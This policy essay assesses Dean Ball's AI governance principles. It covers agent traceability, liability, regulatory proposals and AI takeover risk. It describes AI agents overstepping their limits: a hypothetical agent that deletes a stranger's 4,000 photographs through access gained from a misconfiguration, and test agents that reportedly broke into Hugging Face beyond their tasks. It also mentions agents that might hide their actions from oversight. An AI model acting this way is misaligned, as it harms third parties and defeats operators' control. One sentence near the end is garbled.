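Others are more worried about the companies. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, observes that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that a few closed laboratories now have the best models, the largest computers and much of the talent. Universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI but have little access to the strongest systems built on them. Ball also condemns such an oligopoly in his principles, but he works for one of its members, and the launch post doesn't explain how anyone would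 break it up or restrain it.

It is also hard to know how many AI suppliers there should be. If there were only one, a customer it cut off would have nowhere else to go, but with five, she could try the other four. However, competition also made it easier for the government to get around Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, because other suppliers were ready to step in. A balance of power needs somebody who can refuse and make the refusal effective, and Ball's astronomical metaphor leaves open who that should be.

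### Bounded legibility and the deleted photographs

The sixth principle, which Ball calls bounded legibility, is the most specific of the six. To see what it would do, suppose a baker tells her AI agent to cut the cost of her online storage. The agent finds a large folder that nobody has opened for a year and deletes it, along with the 4,000 photographs inside. The folder belongs to a wedding photographer who has never heard of the baker, and the agent could reach it because the storage company made a mistake in its settings.

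The photographer first has to find out whose agent it was. The storage company's records may show only an account number or the name of the service that ran the agent. The launch post doesn't specify a mechanism, but a car's number plate is a good model. Anyone can read the plate, but the registry releases the owner's name only for a good reason, such as an accident. Similarly, the baker's agent would carry a code, and a trusted body would hold the baker's name and release it if the photographer showed that the agent had damaged her property. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed tools of this sort in "Infrastructure for AI Agents" (2025), including ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company.

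"Bounded" means that the baker keeps her privacy the rest of the time. Ball wrote that free expression requires anonymity and that people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. If the baker asks a chatbot about a lump in her neck, or for help with an angry leaflet about the mayor, she puts nobody else's body or property at risk, so nobody should be able to trace the conversation to her.

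The bounds are hard to set, because tidying up a folder also seemed harmless until it went wrong. A system that recorded only actions that looked high-stakes in advance would have missed it, and one that recorded everything would leave the baker no privacy. A workable rule might depend on what the agent can do. The agent would need a code to delete files, spend money or operate machinery, but not to read or hold a conversation. That would still put many ordinary errands on record, and people would have to trust whoever kept the names.

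Identifying the baker still leaves open who should pay. Ball's second principle makes people responsible for misuse or abuse, but the baker gave a sensible instruction and had no reason to expect trouble. In an ordinary negligence case, the photographer would have to show that somebody had been careless, perhaps the storage company, which got its settings wrong, or the developer, if it sold an agent that deletes things without asking. If a court found that all of them had taken reasonable care, the photographer would receive nothing, even though she knew who was involved. The law could avoid this by making the baker pay regardless of fault, as the common law traditionally did with farmers whose cattle trampled a neighbour's crops. It could also make the developer pay, since the developer knows more about the agent and can do more to improve it.

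Criminals would try to remove the code or steal someone else's. Companies could refuse to deal with agents that had none, as a car park can turn away a car without plates. That would stop careless users and lazy criminals, but not an agent that can break into a company's systems.

Bounded legibility also helps mainly after the damage is done. In July, according to the Crimson, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. People know which company ran the agents, and that company has human directors, so the incident meets Ball's standard fairly well, but that didn't prevent it. A tracing rule can deter careless companies by making them answer for what their agents do, but it can't deter an agent whose operators didn't know what it was doing.

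### How Ball has wanted to regulate AI

Ball already preferred narrow rules before he joined OpenAI. Wiblin notes that Ball opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. The governor vetoed it. Ball backed SB 53, a milder 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He favours steps that would be useful in many possible futures over rules that depend on one forecast being right.

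Wiblin asked Ball how he reconciled his worries about AI with opposing most attempts to govern it. In the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript, Ball calls himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" who still has concerns about the future. His main fear about early regulation was that it would lock society into poor arrangements. This is a serious objection to detailed rules about a technology that changes every few months. But it also applies to inaction, because an agency that comes to depend on an AI system is locked in too.

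In "A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence" (April 2025), Ball proposed that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that would set safety standards and certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball hoped that private bodies would keep up with the technology better than a government agency. The danger is that they would compete for members by setting weaker standards, so the scheme would depend on the government's willingness to withdraw a body's authority.

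Six months later, Ball considered in his newsletter whether to reform existing institutions for AI or build new ones (*The Future and Its Friends*, 2025). His certifying bodies would be new institutions, and so would the keeper of the registry of agents in the photographer's case. Ball is therefore willing to add to the institutions of government, as long as they don't put one office in control of everything.

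The same concern explains his reaction to an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary 30-day government review before companies release frontier models and a process for deciding which models it covers (Small Wars Journal, 2026). According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026), Ball objected that the administration was making its testing procedures secret and centralising oversight in the intelligence agencies. He thought this could lead to "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated". If officials can decide in secret who may use the strongest AI, they gain the kind of power that his August post warns about. OpenAI, which had just hired him, would also benefit from easier releases, but he had held similar views for years.

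Ball has pointed out a weakness in his own approach. He expects companies to make more of the important decisions before they release a model, and neither his certification scheme's protection from lawsuits nor bounded legibility does much about that period. Customers can't misuse an unreleased model, and bystanders may not be harmed until very late. SB 53 at least requires companies to describe their plans for the period before release.

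### Three current proposals

Other people have since made proposals that bear on human control more directly. They would bind very different parties.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Main requirements | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's draft code of conduct | Microsoft's own AI models | Accept shutdown, and fail a task rather than work around the rules | Microsoft |
| US SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | AI developers | Admit government evaluators, and accept liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | A federal regulator and the courts |
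| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Governments that sign it | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Depends on what the governments agree |

Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September. According to THE Journal, an education technology magazine, the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. If the baker's agent followed the code and found a folder it had no clear permission to delete, it would stop and report that it had failed to cut her costs. Some customers would find this irritating and might switch to a company whose agents finish the job. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027.

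The SAFE AI Act would help the photographer most. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so her compensation would no longer depend on the baker having been careless. Developers would also have a financial reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a company has a million agents in use, and each year one in 10,000 causes $20,000 of damage. The company would owe $2 million a year. A safeguard that prevented three-quarters of these accidents would be worth buying if it cost less than $1.5 million a year.

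Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A trillion dollars in damage would bankrupt it and leave most victims uncompensated. The draft would partly address this by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft has only one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

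Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will pursue the agreement through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. An international agreement could address a problem that no company or country can solve alone, because each fears losing business or military strength to rivals that involve fewer people in decisions. Its effect would depend largely on what counts as "human oversight", which could mean a specialist with a day to study a case and the power to stop it, or someone who spends 1.2 seconds on it. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law, so for now the compact wouldn't give British courts anything to enforce.

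All three proposals deal better with AI that goes out of control than with people who hand control over to it. If a planning department lawfully lets its AI system decide every application, nobody can sue, because no identifiable person has suffered an injury that courts recognise. Microsoft's models would allow shutdown, but a department that could no longer do the work itself wouldn't dare to shut them down. The compact could come closest to what Ball wants if its signatories agreed to preserve the staff and skills needed for human oversight, but Burnham's four headings don't yet include such a commitment.

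### What if AI can't be aligned?

Every measure discussed so far assumes that AI systems will do roughly what people tell them. Microsoft can write "accept shutdown" in a code, but it then has to train a model that accepts it. An assistant that misleads the head teacher can't make her a woman expanded, and an agent that hid its actions would defeat the registry. Critics can reasonably object that Ball's principles depend on AI systems following instructions, which nobody knows how to ensure.

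Much of the support for this objection comes from OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) distinguishes an AI system that tries to reach its given goal from one that also holds to good principles in unfamiliar situations. The baker's agent did well at pursuing its goal but badly at holding to good principles. Pachocki thinks that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

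The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. One of the main ways to oversee them is to read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and the institute found that other methods can't yet fully replace this.

Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of AI taking over within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and he admitted that few people share this view.

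EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reported his estimate of a nearly 50% chance of AI takeover within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so the higher figure reflects the lack of precautions, a growing danger, or both. Nobody can check such estimates against past cases, because there are none. Other informed people expect much slower progress, including the forecasting panel that expected AI to surpass humans at office work around the middle of the century. Still, Christiano has led alignment research at OpenAI and headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and even a tenth of his figure would be alarming.

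In the launch post, Ball called it reasonable to fear that superintelligent AI, once "untethered" from its human controllers, could endanger political and economic institutions and even people's lives. He saw the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that agents can go beyond their tasks and build on one another's discoveries in ways their operators neither expected nor authorised. He used this evidence to argue against people who believe decentralisation solves every problem, since spreading AI widely does not make it obey its operators.

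Ball's third principle is the most useful of his six here, because it allows collective action against a small class of serious risks. He wants such action to be narrow and modest. Pachocki's safety standards could be narrow, since they would apply to a handful of companies. But a rule that stopped OpenAI from training its next model would hardly be modest, so Ball will have to decide whether narrowness or modesty matters more to him.

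A further difficulty is that the companies seem to hope AI itself will solve alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, reads Pachocki as ultimately counting on AI systems to do the alignment research. According to Patel's summary, Christiano also hopes that AI will find the answer, and thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. People would then have to judge whether a method that AI proposed for controlling AI really works. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tend to make results worse when they work with an AI that is better than they are. Researchers could improve their chances by testing each method on weaker systems, whose behaviour they can still check, before relying on it for stronger ones. That takes time, which a company will find hard to spare while its rivals keep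 going.
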